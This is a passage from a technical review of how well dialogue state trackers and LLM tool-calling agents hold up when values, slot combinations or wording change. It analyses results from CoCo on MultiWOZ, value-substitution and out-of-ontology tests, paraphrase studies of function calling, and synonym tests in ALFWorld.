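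CoCo can change which slots the user mentions and rewrites the whole utterance. CoCo+ does the same, but falls back on value substitution when no candidate passes the filters. Lai, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable User Dialogue Act Augmentation for Dialogue State Tracking*, found that CoCo succeeded only 57% of the time when generating training examples. If the rate is similar on test conversations, about two-fifths of the altered turns in CoCo+ use the fallback, so they contain new values but no new combination of slots.

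All three methods alter only the latest user utterance. They leave a turn unchanged if the user gave no new information in it, since there is no update to alter.

### The drop under each condition

Li and colleagues tested the trackers TRADE, SimpleTOD and TripPy on MultiWOZ 2.1. They first substituted unfamiliar values into the user's requests. Values that occur in the MultiWOZ test set but not in the training data lowered accuracy by up to 11.8 points. Values from outside the dataset, such as hotel names taken from Wikipedia, lowered it by about another 10 points for each tracker.

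They then used the outside values together with three dictionaries of slot combinations:

- *Frequent* combinations are common in MultiWOZ, such as party size with booking day.
- *Neutral* combinations include any pairing that makes sense within a domain.
- *Rare* combinations seldom occur in MultiWOZ, such as food with party size.

Accuracy fell further at each step from frequent to neutral to rare combinations, and CoCo+ was harder than CoCo, making CoCo+ with rare combinations the hardest condition. Lai and colleagues later trained the same three trackers themselves and tested them on this condition, so the two sets of results can be compared.

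| Experiment | Tracker | Ordinary test (%) | CoCo+, rare (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | TRADE | 49.4 | 18.6 | 30.8 |
| Li and colleagues | TripPy | 61.3 | 35.5 | 25.8 |
| Lai and colleagues | TRADE | 44.08 | 16.65 | 27.43 |
| Lai and colleagues | SimpleTOD | 49.19 | 19.20 | 29.99 |
| Lai and colleagues | TripPy | 57.72 | 28.38 | 29.34 |

Scores also dropped sharply in the second experiment, but this time TripPy lost more than TRADE. It had lost less in the first. TripPy still had the higher score after the drop in both experiments, partly because it started higher.

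TRADE's 18.6% is worse than it looks, because 13.8 of those points came from turns with no new information. CoCo+ does not change those turns, so the score could not have fallen below 13.8%. The points from all other turns fell from 35.6 to 4.8, a loss of 87%.

### Could wrong labels explain the drop?

If the generated sentences often failed to match their labels, a tracker could score badly even when its predictions were right. Li and colleagues therefore sampled 100 turns from the ordinary test, along with the CoCo versions of those turns. Three people with proficient English and a background in language technology judged whether each utterance was fluent and fitted the conversation ("human-like") and whether it expressed exactly the listed update ("correct"). The majority judgement was final.

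| Utterances | Human-like (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by crowd workers | 87 | 85 |
| CoCo, original request | 90 | 91 |
| CoCo, frequent combinations | 90 | 99 |
| CoCo, neutral combinations | 79 | 98 |
| CoCo, rare combinations | 82 | 96 |

In the second row, the generator wrote a new sentence for the user's original request. The crowd workers' own utterances scored lowest for correctness, mainly because MultiWOZ 2.1 has many labelling errors.

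These percentages come from only 100 turns, so a result of 96 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 90% to 98%. But even if 10% of the rare-combination turns had wrong labels, the errors would lower a tracker's score by at most 10 points, compared with the 30.8 points that TRADE lost and the 25.8 that TripPy lost.

Li and colleagues also generated the test without the classifier that removes unrequested slots. Scores fell by another 0.9 to 1.1 points, so letting more of these errors through made little difference.

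The raters could have missed some problems, though, because they judged only the update from each turn and would not have noticed an error in the rest of the belief state, such as the lost party size described earlier. The filter for missing values also checks for words more than meaning. When the update includes free parking or internet, it looks for "parking" or "wifi", so a sentence that declined parking could pass as a request for it. The classifier also makes errors, with a precision of 93.1% and a recall of 91.6% on the original test data. These faults could account for some of the lost points, but they seem unlikely to account for most of them.

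### New values or new combinations?

Value substitution gives the clearest evidence about unfamiliar values, because it keeps the user's slots and most of the original wording. The outside values alone lowered scores by up to about 22 points (11.8 plus about 10). The total loss on CoCo+ with rare combinations was 25.8 points for TripPy and 30.8 for TRADE, so new values may well account for most of it. TripPy also lost about 15 points when Heck and colleagues replaced most values throughout whole conversations (see the next section for this kind of test).

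Some of the new values are also strange. The outside dictionary has hotel guests booking for 30 to 39 people and 30 to 39 nights. It also replaces weekdays with dates such as "april 14th" for hotels and trains, but keeps weekdays for restaurants. Li and colleagues compared TripPy's accuracy slot by slot and found especially large losses in most of the train slots and in the hotel booking day, but didn't single out the restaurant booking day. This suggests that the new date format was a large part of the difficulty, although train requests also had new stations and times.

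Many of the unfamiliar values from inside the dataset are mistakes, because the training data already covers nearly all the test values. The only three unfamiliar foods are "europeon", "brazliian" and "weish". A tracker that copied the misspelling "europeon" would match the label, while one that corrected it to "european" could be marked wrong. Part of the 11.8-point loss may therefore come from typing errors that a real system ought to correct.

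The effect of slot combinations is harder to isolate. Li and colleagues turned off each operation in CoCo in turn and tested the trackers again:

| Version of CoCo | TRADE (%) | SimpleTOD (%) | TripPy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations | 26.2 | 31.6 | 42.3 |
| Without dropping slots | 25.7 | 31.1 | 42.1 |
| Without adding slots | 30.4 | 36.0 | 50.4 |
| Without changing values | 34.1 | 40.9 | 48.3 |

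Keeping the user's original values helped TRADE and SimpleTOD more than leaving out the added slots did. TRADE recovered 7.9 points with the original values and 4.2 without the added slots. TripPy recovered more from leaving out the added slots (8.1 points) than from keeping the original values (6.0).

These figures don't cleanly separate the loss caused by unfamiliar values from the loss caused by unfamiliar slot combinations. An added slot brings an unfamiliar value with it, so turning off "change" still leaves new values in the test. Added slots also make a turn harder to get right under joint goal accuracy, even if the combination is common, because an error in any slot fails the whole turn. This may be why scores fell slightly when CoCo stopped dropping slots.

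Comparing frequent with rare combinations avoids some of this, because CoCo adds slots in both conditions. But the two conditions also add different values. If a user has given a hotel's price range, the frequent dictionary adds its area, star rating, type, parking or internet, which all have familiar values. The rare dictionary adds a name, day, party size or length of stay, which all have unfamiliar values. If the user has given the booking day instead, the pattern is largely reversed. The published averages don't show which effect was larger.

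The "frequent" and "rare" labels also overlap. A train request that gives both a departure station and an arrival time counts as frequent if the arrival time was added, but rare if the departure station was added.

The experiment lacks a test with rare combinations of familiar values, such as a Chinese restaurant for eight people in a dataset where "Chinese" and "eight" are both common but rarely appear together. The loss on that test would show how much the combinations matter by themselves.

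When Lai and colleagues retrained TripPy with only value-substituted examples added to its training data, its score on CoCo+ with rare combinations rose from 28.38% to 39.42%. Adding CoCo's own conversations instead raised it to 56.50%. This suggests that new values explain some of the original failure, but training on them wasn't enough to fix it. The additional gain from CoCo's conversations may not come entirely from learning rare combinations, because those conversations also shared the test's writing style.

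### What "counterfactual" means here

CoCo changes the user's wording along with the request, which makes its results harder to interpret. Cho and colleagues say they left such tests out of CheckDST because they couldn't separate the effect of a new goal from the effects of paraphrasing and unfamiliar names. CoCo also generated sentences for users' original requests, which would have been a suitable comparison. Li and colleagues had people rate those sentences but didn't report how the trackers scored on them. Their back-translation test suggests that wording alone matters little, but its paraphrases were light.

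The stricter, causal meaning of "counterfactual" would avoid this problem. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) explains this meaning using three levels of causal reasoning proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Association* is about patterns in observed data, such as which words usually accompany a request for Chinese food. *Intervention* is about what happens when someone changes a cause, such as what users would tend to write if they were given that request. A *counterfactual* is about one particular event, such as what this user would have written on this occasion had they wanted Chinese food and everything else been the same.

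For a language model, "everything else" includes the random choices made while writing the sentence. Ravfogel and colleagues represent each choice as

next word = the word with the highest (score + random noise)

The method infers noise values that could have produced a sentence the model has already written. It then changes something about the model and generates the sentence again with the same noise. Any difference between the two sentences therefore comes from the change and its knock-on effects.

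CoCo changes the user's goal and writes a new sentence without using the old one, so in Pearl's terms it is closer to an intervention than to a counterfactual. Value substitution is closer to a counterfactual because it keeps the user's wording, but it does this by editing the text, without modelling how the user chose the words.

Machine-learning researchers also use "counterfactual" for the smallest change to an input that makes a model give a different answer. *CoCoGEC* (2026), a study of automatic grammar correction that is unrelated to CoCo despite the name, describes the general definition as finding

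the text c that minimises distance(x, c), where the model's answer changes from y to y′

*A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) describes how people who write counterfactual examples by hand are told to make minimal edits. A CoCo request, by contrast, can differ from the original in several slots and in most of its words. CoCo also chooses requests without consulting the tracker, which is an advantage for measurement. Unlike Einolghozati and colleagues, Li and colleagues didn't select test items that changed a model's answer, so their scores are ordinary averages over the generated test.

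### Do the generated requests resemble those of real users?

The requests are new, but they are still worded like those in MultiWOZ. Li and colleagues measured variety by the share of distinct word sequences in each test set. For four-word sequences, it was 15.1% in the ordinary test set and 16.6% in the CoCo test set, and for single words it was 0.9% in both. The generator was trained on crowd workers' sentences, so it produces similar ones. It can apply that style to new subjects, and Salesforce gives examples about booking flights, which MultiWOZ doesn't cover. But requests written in fragments or phrased indirectly would be as unlike the generator's training data as the tracker's.

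CoCo also covers a narrow range of user behaviour. Lai and colleagues point out that it keeps the same domain and the same kind of dialogue act. If the system asks which area a user prefers, CoCo won't have the user ignore the question and ask about trains. It also doesn't handle values that refer back to earlier ones, such as a taxi that must arrive "by the time of my reservation". Lai and colleagues add that it can't handle yes-or-no slots, which is slightly too strong. CoCo's dictionaries include parking and internet, but the only value they allow for either is "yes".

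Lai and colleagues designed a generator to cover more of these cases. It first decides at random whether the user accepts a recommendation, answers the system's question, volunteers more details, changes the subject or refers back to an earlier value, and then writes the sentence. It succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 57% for CoCo. But they used it to produce training data and tested robustness on CoCo+, so their study doesn't show how much accuracy trackers lose on the wider range of requests.

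For these reasons, 18.6% isn't an estimate of how TRADE would do with the public. Real users would make the task harder with unfamiliar wording and behaviour that CoCo leaves out, but they would also make many routine requests, and very few would book a hotel for 38 people for 35 nights. The dictionaries determine how often each slot and value appears, and Li and colleagues didn't base those frequencies on records of real use. The CoCo scores are more useful for showing that a tracker can do well on the standard test and fail on simple requests that the test omits.

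*Counterfactual Matters* (Huang, 2021) reports a similar fall, from 50.91% to 16.27%, for trackers that generate values, using a separate counterfactual test. To test models that estimate user satisfaction, *CAUSE* (2024) generates alternative system replies instead of user requests, and it cites CoCo as earlier work.

All the CoCo results above come from trackers developed in 2019 and 2020, so they don't establish how a large language model would respond to the same changes. The closest recent evidence is from *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (2025), which tested a different change. It used GPT-4o to extend MultiWOZ 2.1 to conversations with more than one user, then tested five language models on the result. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had some of the larger performance losses, even though GPT-4o had generated the added material.

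## What do intrinsic probes and unseen values reveal about the cause?

Trackers appear to fail mainly because they learn particular names in training and then don't pick up different ones from the conversation. CoCo couldn't isolate this cause because it changed the wording and slots as well as the values. Tests that replace only the values isolate it better, and one also examines which part of a tracker fails. Trackers that generate values often output a name from training that nobody has mentioned. Trackers that copy values from the conversation can't make this error, but they may miss a new name or assign it to the wrong slot.

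### Replacing values throughout a conversation

Value substitution in CoCo changes only the latest user utterance. Huang and three colleagues at China Mobile Research replaced values in the whole conversation. Their method has one setting, m, which is the percentage of values to replace:

1. Select m% of the slot values in the conversation's final belief state.
2. Keep a selected value if its text doesn't appear in the conversation.
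3. For each of the others, draw a new value from the dataset's list for that slot.
4. Update the conversation, and the belief state at every turn, to match.
5. Have people check the result.

In the team's example, a user wants a taxi from Saint John's College to Pizza Hut Fen Ditton, leaving after 17:15. The altered version changes the destination to Cineworld Cinema and the time to 10:00, but keeps all the other words the same.

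The team tested TRADE and two trackers derived from its design. MERET adds a pretrained language model and reinforcement learning, while LCDSG marks who is speaking and learns an extra language-modelling task. Because the three are so similar, any result they share is evidence about this design more than about trackers in general.

| Values replaced, m (%) | TRADE, joint goal accuracy (%) | MERET (%) | LCDSG (%) |
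|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.13 | 50.91 | 51.03 |
| 10 | 45.85 | 47.69 | 47.77 |
| 20 | 38.26 | 39.77 | 40.84 |
| 30 | 32.90 | 34.42 | 35.57 |
| 50 | 25.95 | 26.86 | 28.19 |
| 80 | 19.07 | 20.39 | 21.12 |
| 90 | 17.68 | 18.55 | 20.32 |
| 100 | 15.53 | 16.27 | 17.59 |

Each tracker lost more than 33 points, and over two-thirds of that loss came by m = 50. Joint goal accuracy would produce this pattern even if every replacement were equally difficult, because a turn counts as wrong if any slot is wrong, and later replacements often affect turns that are already wrong.

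Some of the altered conversations may have been faulty. The paper doesn't explain what happens when two slots share a value, such as a restaurant that is also a taxi's destination. If each slot received a different name, the conversation could contradict itself. The list of values may also have contained errors, because the team probably used MultiWOZ 2.0. TRADE's score of 49.13% is closer to its usual score on that version than on 2.1. Eric and colleagues counted 24 different values for a hotel's area in the training data of version 2.0, which their corrections reduced to 7. The human checks may have caught such problems, but the paper doesn't say how many they found.

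### Which part of TRADE fails?

An *intrinsic probe* examines a model's inner parts as well as its final score. Huang's team scored TRADE's slot gate separately from the generator that writes the values.

| Values replaced, m (%) | Slot gate accuracy (%) | Generator accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.61 | 89.49 |
| 20 | 97.46 | 83.13 |
| 50 | 97.22 | 72.63 |
| 80 | 97.00 | 62.65 |
| 100 | 96.81 | 56.79 |

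Changing the values hardly affects the gate's task, because "I need a train from" shows that the departure slot needs a value, whatever name comes next. The generator, however, has to produce the correct name.

Like slot accuracy, the gate's score probably includes many empty slots, which makes the gate look slightly more robust than it is. Yang, Huang and Mao (2020), in *Context-Sensitive Generation Network for Handing Unknown Slot Values in Dialogue State Tracking*, counted an average of 5.41 filled slots per turn in MultiWOZ 2.1, out of 30. If the gate's score covers all 30 slots, its fall of 0.8 points means 0.24 more errors per turn. If all of those errors were on filled slots, accuracy on filled slots would drop by about 4.4 points. This is far less than the generator's loss of 32.7 points, so the generator is the main source of the new errors.

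### Why more weight on the vocabulary is a mistake

TRADE calculates the probability of each word as g × P_vocabulary(word) + (1 − g) × P_conversation(word), so a high g favours words learned in training and a low g favours copying from the conversation. As Huang's team replaced more values, g rose in the train slots, although it should fall for an unfamiliar name.

Suppose a user wants to leave from "Eastmere", which never occurred in training. The vocabulary part gives "eastmere" a probability of 0 and "cambridge" 0.8. The copying part gives "eastmere" 0.9 and "cambridge" 0, since nobody has mentioned Cambridge.

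| g | P("eastmere") | P("cambridge") | TRADE writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | eastmere |
| 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | cambridge |

The copying part finds the right name both times, but the higher g overrides it. Wu and colleagues compute g from the generator's current state, the previous word and a summary of the conversation, using weights that stay fixed after training. None of these directly measures whether a name is familiar.

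The component scores show that the generator makes most of the new errors, but the rise in g only suggests why. The previous word helps determine g, so a high g could result from an earlier wrong word as well as cause the next one. The team could have tested this by holding g at its original level and counting how many errors disappeared, but they report no such experiment. Most of the replacement names probably also appeared in the training data, so the vocabulary part could sometimes have supplied the right name.

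The evidence about attention is weaker. Attention weights determine how strongly a model draws on each word of its input, and in TRADE the weights on the conversation are also the probabilities of copying each word. If they shifted away from the right word, copying would get worse. But the paper shows such a shift in only one conversation, where a hotel's price range changes from expensive to moderate and the attention for its star rating changes as well. One example doesn't show how common such shifts are or how many errors they cause.

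### Does the fall in Cambridge's share explain the errors?

Huang's team attributed the errors to distribution shift. The worst-affected slot was the train's departure station, where the error rate rose from 2.55% to 20.69%. Cambridge accounted for 46.8% of departures in the original test, much as in the training data, but only 3.7% after the team replaced every value it could. That is close to the 2.9% expected from an even draw over the 35 departure values that Eric and colleagues list in the training data of version 2.0. The F1 score for Cambridge fell from 0.956 to 0.321.

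F1 can fall this way even if the tracker's error rates stay the same. Suppose a tracker recognises 96% of requests to leave from Cambridge and wrongly answers "cambridge" for 4% of the others. Here is how it would do on 10,000 requests:

| | Cambridge at 46.8% | Cambridge at 3.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for Cambridge | 4,680 | 370 |
| Recognised | 4,493 | 355 |
| Missed | 187 | 15 |
| Requests for other stations | 5,320 | 9,630 |
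| Wrongly answered "cambridge" | 213 | 385 |
| Precision | 95.5% | 48.0% |
| Recall | 96% | 96% |
| F1 | 0.957 | 0.640 |

The tracker makes 400 errors in both cases, but F1 falls by a third when Cambridge is rare because there are fewer correct "cambridge" answers to offset the false ones.

This can't account for the whole fall in the experiment. Even if every original error had been a false "cambridge", F1 would have dropped only to about 0.49. It fell to 0.321, so the tracker must also have made errors at a higher rate. If it still recognised 96% of the real Cambridge requests, it would have had to answer "cambridge" for about 15% of the others. That would be strong evidence of memorisation, but the team didn't publish which wrong names the tracker gave.

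If distribution shift is the cause, slots whose training values are most uneven should suffer most from an even draw. Qian and colleagues measured unevenness with normalised entropy:

normalised entropy = Σ rᵢ × log_R(1/rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of value i, and R is the number of values. The result is 0 if only one value occurs and 1 if all are equally common. It was 0.753 for train destinations, 0.776 for departures and 0.999 for the day of travel. Errors increased most for the two station slots in the substitution test, which fits the explanation. But station names differ from days in other ways. There are more of them, many are longer, and a user often gives two in one sentence, which a tracker can mix up.

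Comparing common values with rare ones is more direct. Heck and colleagues did this for TripPy in 2020, grouping values by how often each occurred in training. TripPy found values much more reliably once they occurred about 50 times. But it found values that were absent from training about as well as other uncommon ones. The team suggested this was because many unseen values were times of day, which have a fixed format.

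### Two tests with names from outside the dataset

A dataset's *ontology* lists its slots and their permitted values. The substitution test used values from the ontology, while two other tests used values outside it, called *out-of-ontology* values.

Heck and colleagues replaced most values in the MultiWOZ test set by hand with fictional but meaningful ones, always using the same replacement for the same original value. About 84% of the more than 1,000 distinct slot-value pairs in the new test set were unseen.

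Qian and colleagues made the second in 2021 by replacing only names, departure points and destinations with values from the Schema-Guided dataset, another collection of task-oriented conversations. They say they matched each slot with a similar one in that dataset. But Heck and colleagues, who ran both tests in 2022, say names were shared across all the slots, so a restaurant can become a train stop and a street name can become a hotel. The replacement for a given name also varies between conversations.

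| Test | Tracker | How it finds values | Original (%) | Replaced (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heck and colleagues | TripPy | copies | 55.3 | 40.1 | 15.2 |
| Qian and colleagues | TripPy | copies | 55.3 | 29.2 | 26.1 |
| Qian and colleagues | DST-BART | generates | 56.0 | 27.0 | 29.0 |

The scores are joint goal accuracy, and DST-BART is a tracker that Qian's team built from the pretrained model BART.

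TripPy initially appeared to do well on the first test. The 2020 paper reported accuracy for each slot and concluded that unseen values did not considerably impair performance. Accuracy held up for most slots, with the train slots the main exception. The joint goal accuracy of 40.1%, published two years later, is less reassuring, because errors in a few slots are enough to make many turns count as wrong.

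Giving each value the same replacement every time may have understated TripPy's accuracy on the train slots. Cambridge is a very common destination, so its one fictional substitute would also appear often. If TripPy handled that name poorly, accuracy for the whole slot would fall. The second test avoids this by varying the replacements.

### Copying trackers fail too

Qian and colleagues blamed DST-BART's loss on memorised names. In one conversation, the system books a room at "hotel kings cross", but DST-BART records "a and b guest house", which nobody has mentioned. Cho and colleagues' scrambled names caused the same kind of error in BART-DST. Memorisation wasn't total, however, as DST-BART correctly recorded the equally unfamiliar "cinelux almaden cinema" in the same conversation as the hotel error.

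SimpleTOD made a similar mistake in an ordinary conversation. The user gave only a day of travel, and the model recorded the day correctly but added Cambridge as the destination.

TripPy copies names from the conversation, so it can't invent them, yet it scored only about 2 points higher than DST-BART on the second test, a difference within the variation between training runs. Invented names therefore can't be the only reason that test is hard.

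Heck and colleagues traced the loss in their own copying design mainly to the slot gate, whose performance fell by a relative 23.3% on the train slots and 6.4% on the others. They think this is because most of the replacement stations look like names from other domains. If a user asks for a train to somewhere that sounds like a restaurant, the gate may miss the destination. The drop was smaller for taxi slots, perhaps because taxis already go to many kinds of place. Hiding values in the system's utterances also helped their newer tracker, TripPy-R, on this test, as a later section describes.

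TRADE's gate was probably steadier because the substitution test took each new value from the same slot's list, so one station was replaced by another. TripPy's gate also has a more complex task, since it must predict where to copy a value from as well as whether the slot needs one.

The gate's errors still come from training, but they involve types of name rather than particular names. Relying on types is often sensible, because real train stops aren't restaurants. Some of the loss on the second test therefore comes from requests that users would rarely make, which makes the loss a poor estimate of how well a tracker would work in a new city.

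### Memorised names or faulty copying?

A generator may also write the wrong name because it can't copy a new one properly. TRADE represents every word outside its vocabulary with the same placeholder. If both words of "da vinci" are unknown, then after copying "da" the generator receives only the placeholder as its previous word, which doesn't show whether it has just written "da" or "vinci".

Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing words in the training vocabulary with the placeholder. In the restaurant domain, with 70% of the words in the test values removed, TRADE got 85.5% of fully known values right, 80.6% of values with one unknown word, and 63.9% of values with two or more. Also giving the generator information about the copied word's context raised the last figure to as much as 76.7%. Some failures on new names therefore come from the copying mechanism, even when the model hasn't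 memorised a competing name.

Newer models make similar errors without this limitation. Soltau, Shafran and colleagues (2022), in *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)*, examined trackers built on T5, a pretrained model that splits unfamiliar words into smaller known pieces. They gave one of them written requests with altered values:

| Request | Value the tracker recorded |
|---|---|
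| "i want to go to new york" | cambridge |
| "i want to go to dublin" | ely |
| "train leaving at 17:41" | 17:43 |
| "train leaving at 19:12" | 19:00 |

Each recorded value is the one the team had replaced. Four chosen examples don't show how often this happens, so the team also rebuilt the evaluation sets. They gave trains and buses random American cities, gave hotels and restaurants the names of real American ones, and shifted the times. These replacements kept to the right type, unlike the shared names in the second out-of-ontology test. The table gives joint goal accuracy on written text from the development set. The D3ST trackers also receive short descriptions of the slots and their possible values.

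| Tracker | Original values (%) | New values (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic T5 tracker | 55.4 | 20.8 | 34.6 |
| D3ST, base | 54.2 | 22.0 | 32.2 |
| D3ST, large | 54.5 | 25.2 | 29.3 |
| D3ST, XXL | 57.8 | 43.1 | 14.7 |

The basic tracker lost more than DST-BART did, so a large failure doesn't require names of the wrong type. The tracker was also capable of recording new names. Soltau and colleagues trained it on about 100 times as many examples, made by inserting varied names and times into the original conversations, and its accuracy on written text with new values rose from 20.1% to 41.7%. The added names came from a different list from those in the test, so it couldn't have just memorised the answers. This is the clearest evidence that the narrow range of values in the original training data caused much of the failure.

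Model size also affected how much accuracy D3ST lost. Of its three versions, which use T5 models of different sizes, the largest lost less than half as much as the smallest. The two differed by only 3.6 points on the original values, so the standard test barely showed how much less the largest depended on familiar values.

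## Are large language models that interpret requests less sensitive to wording?

Large language models seem to lose little accuracy when a user rewords a request lightly and keeps the same names and numbers. They lose more when the user calls something by a different name, adds other text around the request or changes a detail midway. Most of the evidence comes from small models or models released in 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't show how the strongest current systems would perform.

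### Rewording makes invalid requests harder to catch

In *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026) had language models turn a network operator's request into a list of requirements that software can enforce. For example, a request to run a service at the edge of the network on a machine with at least 2 GB of memory should become layer = edge and memory ≥ 2 GB. Each requirement resembles a slot and its value, with a comparison sign added.

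Of the 716 requests, 195 are invalid because they are ambiguous, contradictory, garbled or about something the system doesn't support. The model should answer these with an empty list. The older tracker tests didn't measure whether a model could do this.

The researchers rewrote each request in three ways, making 2,148 new versions:

- **Wrapped:** the request stays close to the original, but with related sentences before and after it.
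- **Restructured:** the request has new wording, a different order and a sentence of background.
- **Hurried list:** the request becomes a list of short lines with typos and abbreviations such as "pls".

Claude Sonnet 5.5 helped write the versions, and automatic checks confirmed that they preserved numbers, units and service names. The team then used them to test two Qwen3.5 models and two Gemma 4 models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model received four kinds of prompt, with or without three worked examples and with or without an instruction to reason step by step, for a total of 16 configurations.

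Rewording lowered the rejection rate for invalid requests in 15 of the 16 configurations, by up to 18.8 points. It lowered F1 on valid requests in 14, by up to 9.4 points. The rejection rate fell most for Gemma 4 E4B with neither examples nor reasoning, from 80% to about 61%.

Examples in the prompt reduced the losses. With neither examples nor reasoning, the models' rejection rates fell by 8.7 to 18.8 points. With examples, the rejection rates of both Qwen models and Gemma 4 E4B fell by 4.4 to 11.4 points, and their F1 fell by at most 2.5 points. The rejection rate fell in every configuration except Gemma 4 E2B with examples alone, which had rejected only 1.5% of invalid requests to begin with.

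A reviewer agreed with 95% of a sample of the rewrites, so rewrites that accidentally repaired a fault could explain a few points of the loss, but not the largest drops. Each version also changes several things at once, so the figures combine the effects of new wording, extra text and typos. The models missed more contradictions in restructured requests and lists, and missed more garbled requests when ordinary sentences surrounded them.

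### From slots to tool calls

A language model's output now takes several forms:

| Output | What the user says | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | "A table for two at 18:00, please." | book_table(people=2, time="18:00") |
| Specification | "Run it at the edge with at least 2 GB of memory." | layer = edge, memory ≥ 2 GB |
| Series of actions | "Put a book on the side table." | find a book, pick it up, go to the side table, put it down |

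To make a *tool call*, the model reads descriptions of the available functions, picks one and fills in its parameters. These parameters serve the same purpose as slots, so the basic paraphrase test still applies. It also has the same scoring problem, because a correct value can be marked wrong if its format differs from the answer key.

Other parts of the older tests don't transfer as well. Many tool-call tests use a single request, so an error can't persist from turn to turn as it does in joint goal accuracy. A general language model also may not have been trained on conversations from the same collection as the test, so it's harder to tell how far a new wording departs from its training data.

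A model can be right to respond differently when the wording of a request changes. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes coding requests where asking a model to "write" a function often triggers a tool call, while asking it to "discuss" the function can produce a text reply. The two requests differ in meaning, so comparing them is closer to a counterfactual test than a paraphrase test.

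### Why two tests of tool calls disagree

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, found substantial losses on reworded requests. They had Llama 3.1-70B paraphrase 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test set. A manual check of 50 paraphrases found no change of meaning.

| Model | Original requests, calls right (%) | Reworded requests, calls right (%) | Points lost |
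|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 84.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5 | 85.0 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5 | 83.5 | 13.0 |
| o1-mini | 90.5 | 77.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 96.5 | 82.5 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 94.5 | 78.5 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5 | 76.5 | 16.0 |
| Granite 3.1-8B | 94.5 | 77.0 | 17.5 |

All of these models date from 2024. The table omits a ninth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its published scores are the same as GPT-4o mini's and do not match the percentage drop printed beside them.

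Much of the loss in accuracy may come from the scoring. For example, one original request mentions "Miami,Florida", and its paraphrase uses "Miami,FL". Models answered the paraphrase with "Miami, FL", but the answer key accepts only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70% to 90% of errors were mismatched parameter values, and they attribute most failures to the scoring.

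Llama 3.1-70B, for example, got 35 of the 200 reworded requests wrong. If 70% to 90% of those were value mismatches, only about 4 to 11 were other errors. However, the researchers didn't report how many mismatches were harmless. Some could be real mistakes, and even "Miami, FL" would be a problem for a weather service that required the full state name.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, found much smaller losses. They tested 21 models on 199 tasks from five public test sets. GPT-5 mini paraphrased the users' requests under instructions to keep every location, name, number and date. Accuracy fell for 18 models, stayed the same for one and rose for two, with a median loss of 2 points. They also tried typos and reworded the developers' descriptions of tools and parameters:

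| What changed | Best result (points) | Worst result (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the user's request | +1.0 | −8.5 |
| Typos in the user's request | −3.0 | −13.1 |
| Wording of tool descriptions | +1.5 | −4.5 |
| Wording of parameter descriptions | +1.5 | −5.0 |

For each model, the 95% interval around the effect of paraphrasing extended about 9 points either way and included zero. This is close to a null result, although it doesn't rule out a moderate loss for a particular model. The intervals are as wide as they would be for two unrelated samples of 199 requests. Comparing each request with its own paraphrase would probably narrow them and might reveal a small but real loss. The 18 falls also suggest a loss, but they aren't independent, because the models shared the same paraphrases and many came from the same families.

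The two studies' results probably differ mainly because Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's paraphrases often changed how a name was written, while Zhou and colleagues kept names fixed. Li and colleagues also kept slot values fixed in their back-translation test of older trackers, and they too found small losses. Many of Zhou and colleagues' paraphrases also made only small changes. In one request with a long conversation history, the paraphrase replaced "account number" with "account ID".

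The typo result needs some caution because a few typos altered the answer. One changed a doctor's name to "Dr. Smmith", so it was unclear which spelling the tool call should contain.

Wording can also affect comparisons between methods. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that tools made models more accurate on questions that a program could answer, but also made the comparison with unaided reasoning depend more on wording. On questions about molecules, this added dependence on wording was no longer detected in the groups tested when models used their built-in tool-calling format.

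### When a book becomes a novel

An agent that acts over many steps can fail because the user's name for an object differs from the name used in the agent's environment. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. The researchers applied 29 types of paraphrase to 226 instructions, producing 6,554 new ones. Some paraphrases changed how the user asked, as in "could you put a book in the sidetable?". Others changed the object's name, such as from "book" to "novel".

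The tests covered five general models with 7 to 24 billion parameters and smaller agents trained on ALFWorld with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing the task. Every model completed fewer tasks after rewording, with relative falls of 21% to 52%. The agents in the last two rows of the table are built on Qwen2.5-7B and named after their training methods.

| Agent | Original instructions, tasks completed (%) | Reworded instructions, tasks completed (%) | Points lost |
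|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3, 24B | 80.7 | 63.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.1 | 60.1 | 22.0 |
| GiGPO-7B | 95.8 | 61.8 | 34.0 |
| PPO-7B | 86.0 | 49.8 | 36.2 |

GiGPO-7B led the larger Qwen3-14B by 13.7 points on the original instructions but by only 1.7 on reworded ones. The original test instructions followed the same few templates as its training instructions, so some of its advantage depended on familiar wording.

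Replacing an object's name with a synonym caused most of the drop in performance. The agents trained with reinforcement learning usually coped when the user added a word, as in "hardcover book", or asked politely. Not knowing the synonyms doesn't explain the drop, because the 7-billion-parameter models matched nearly 80% of them to the right label when given a complete list of object labels. But during a task, agents that could see the target took it over 90% of the time when the instruction used its original label, and only 20% to 56% of the time when it used a synonym.

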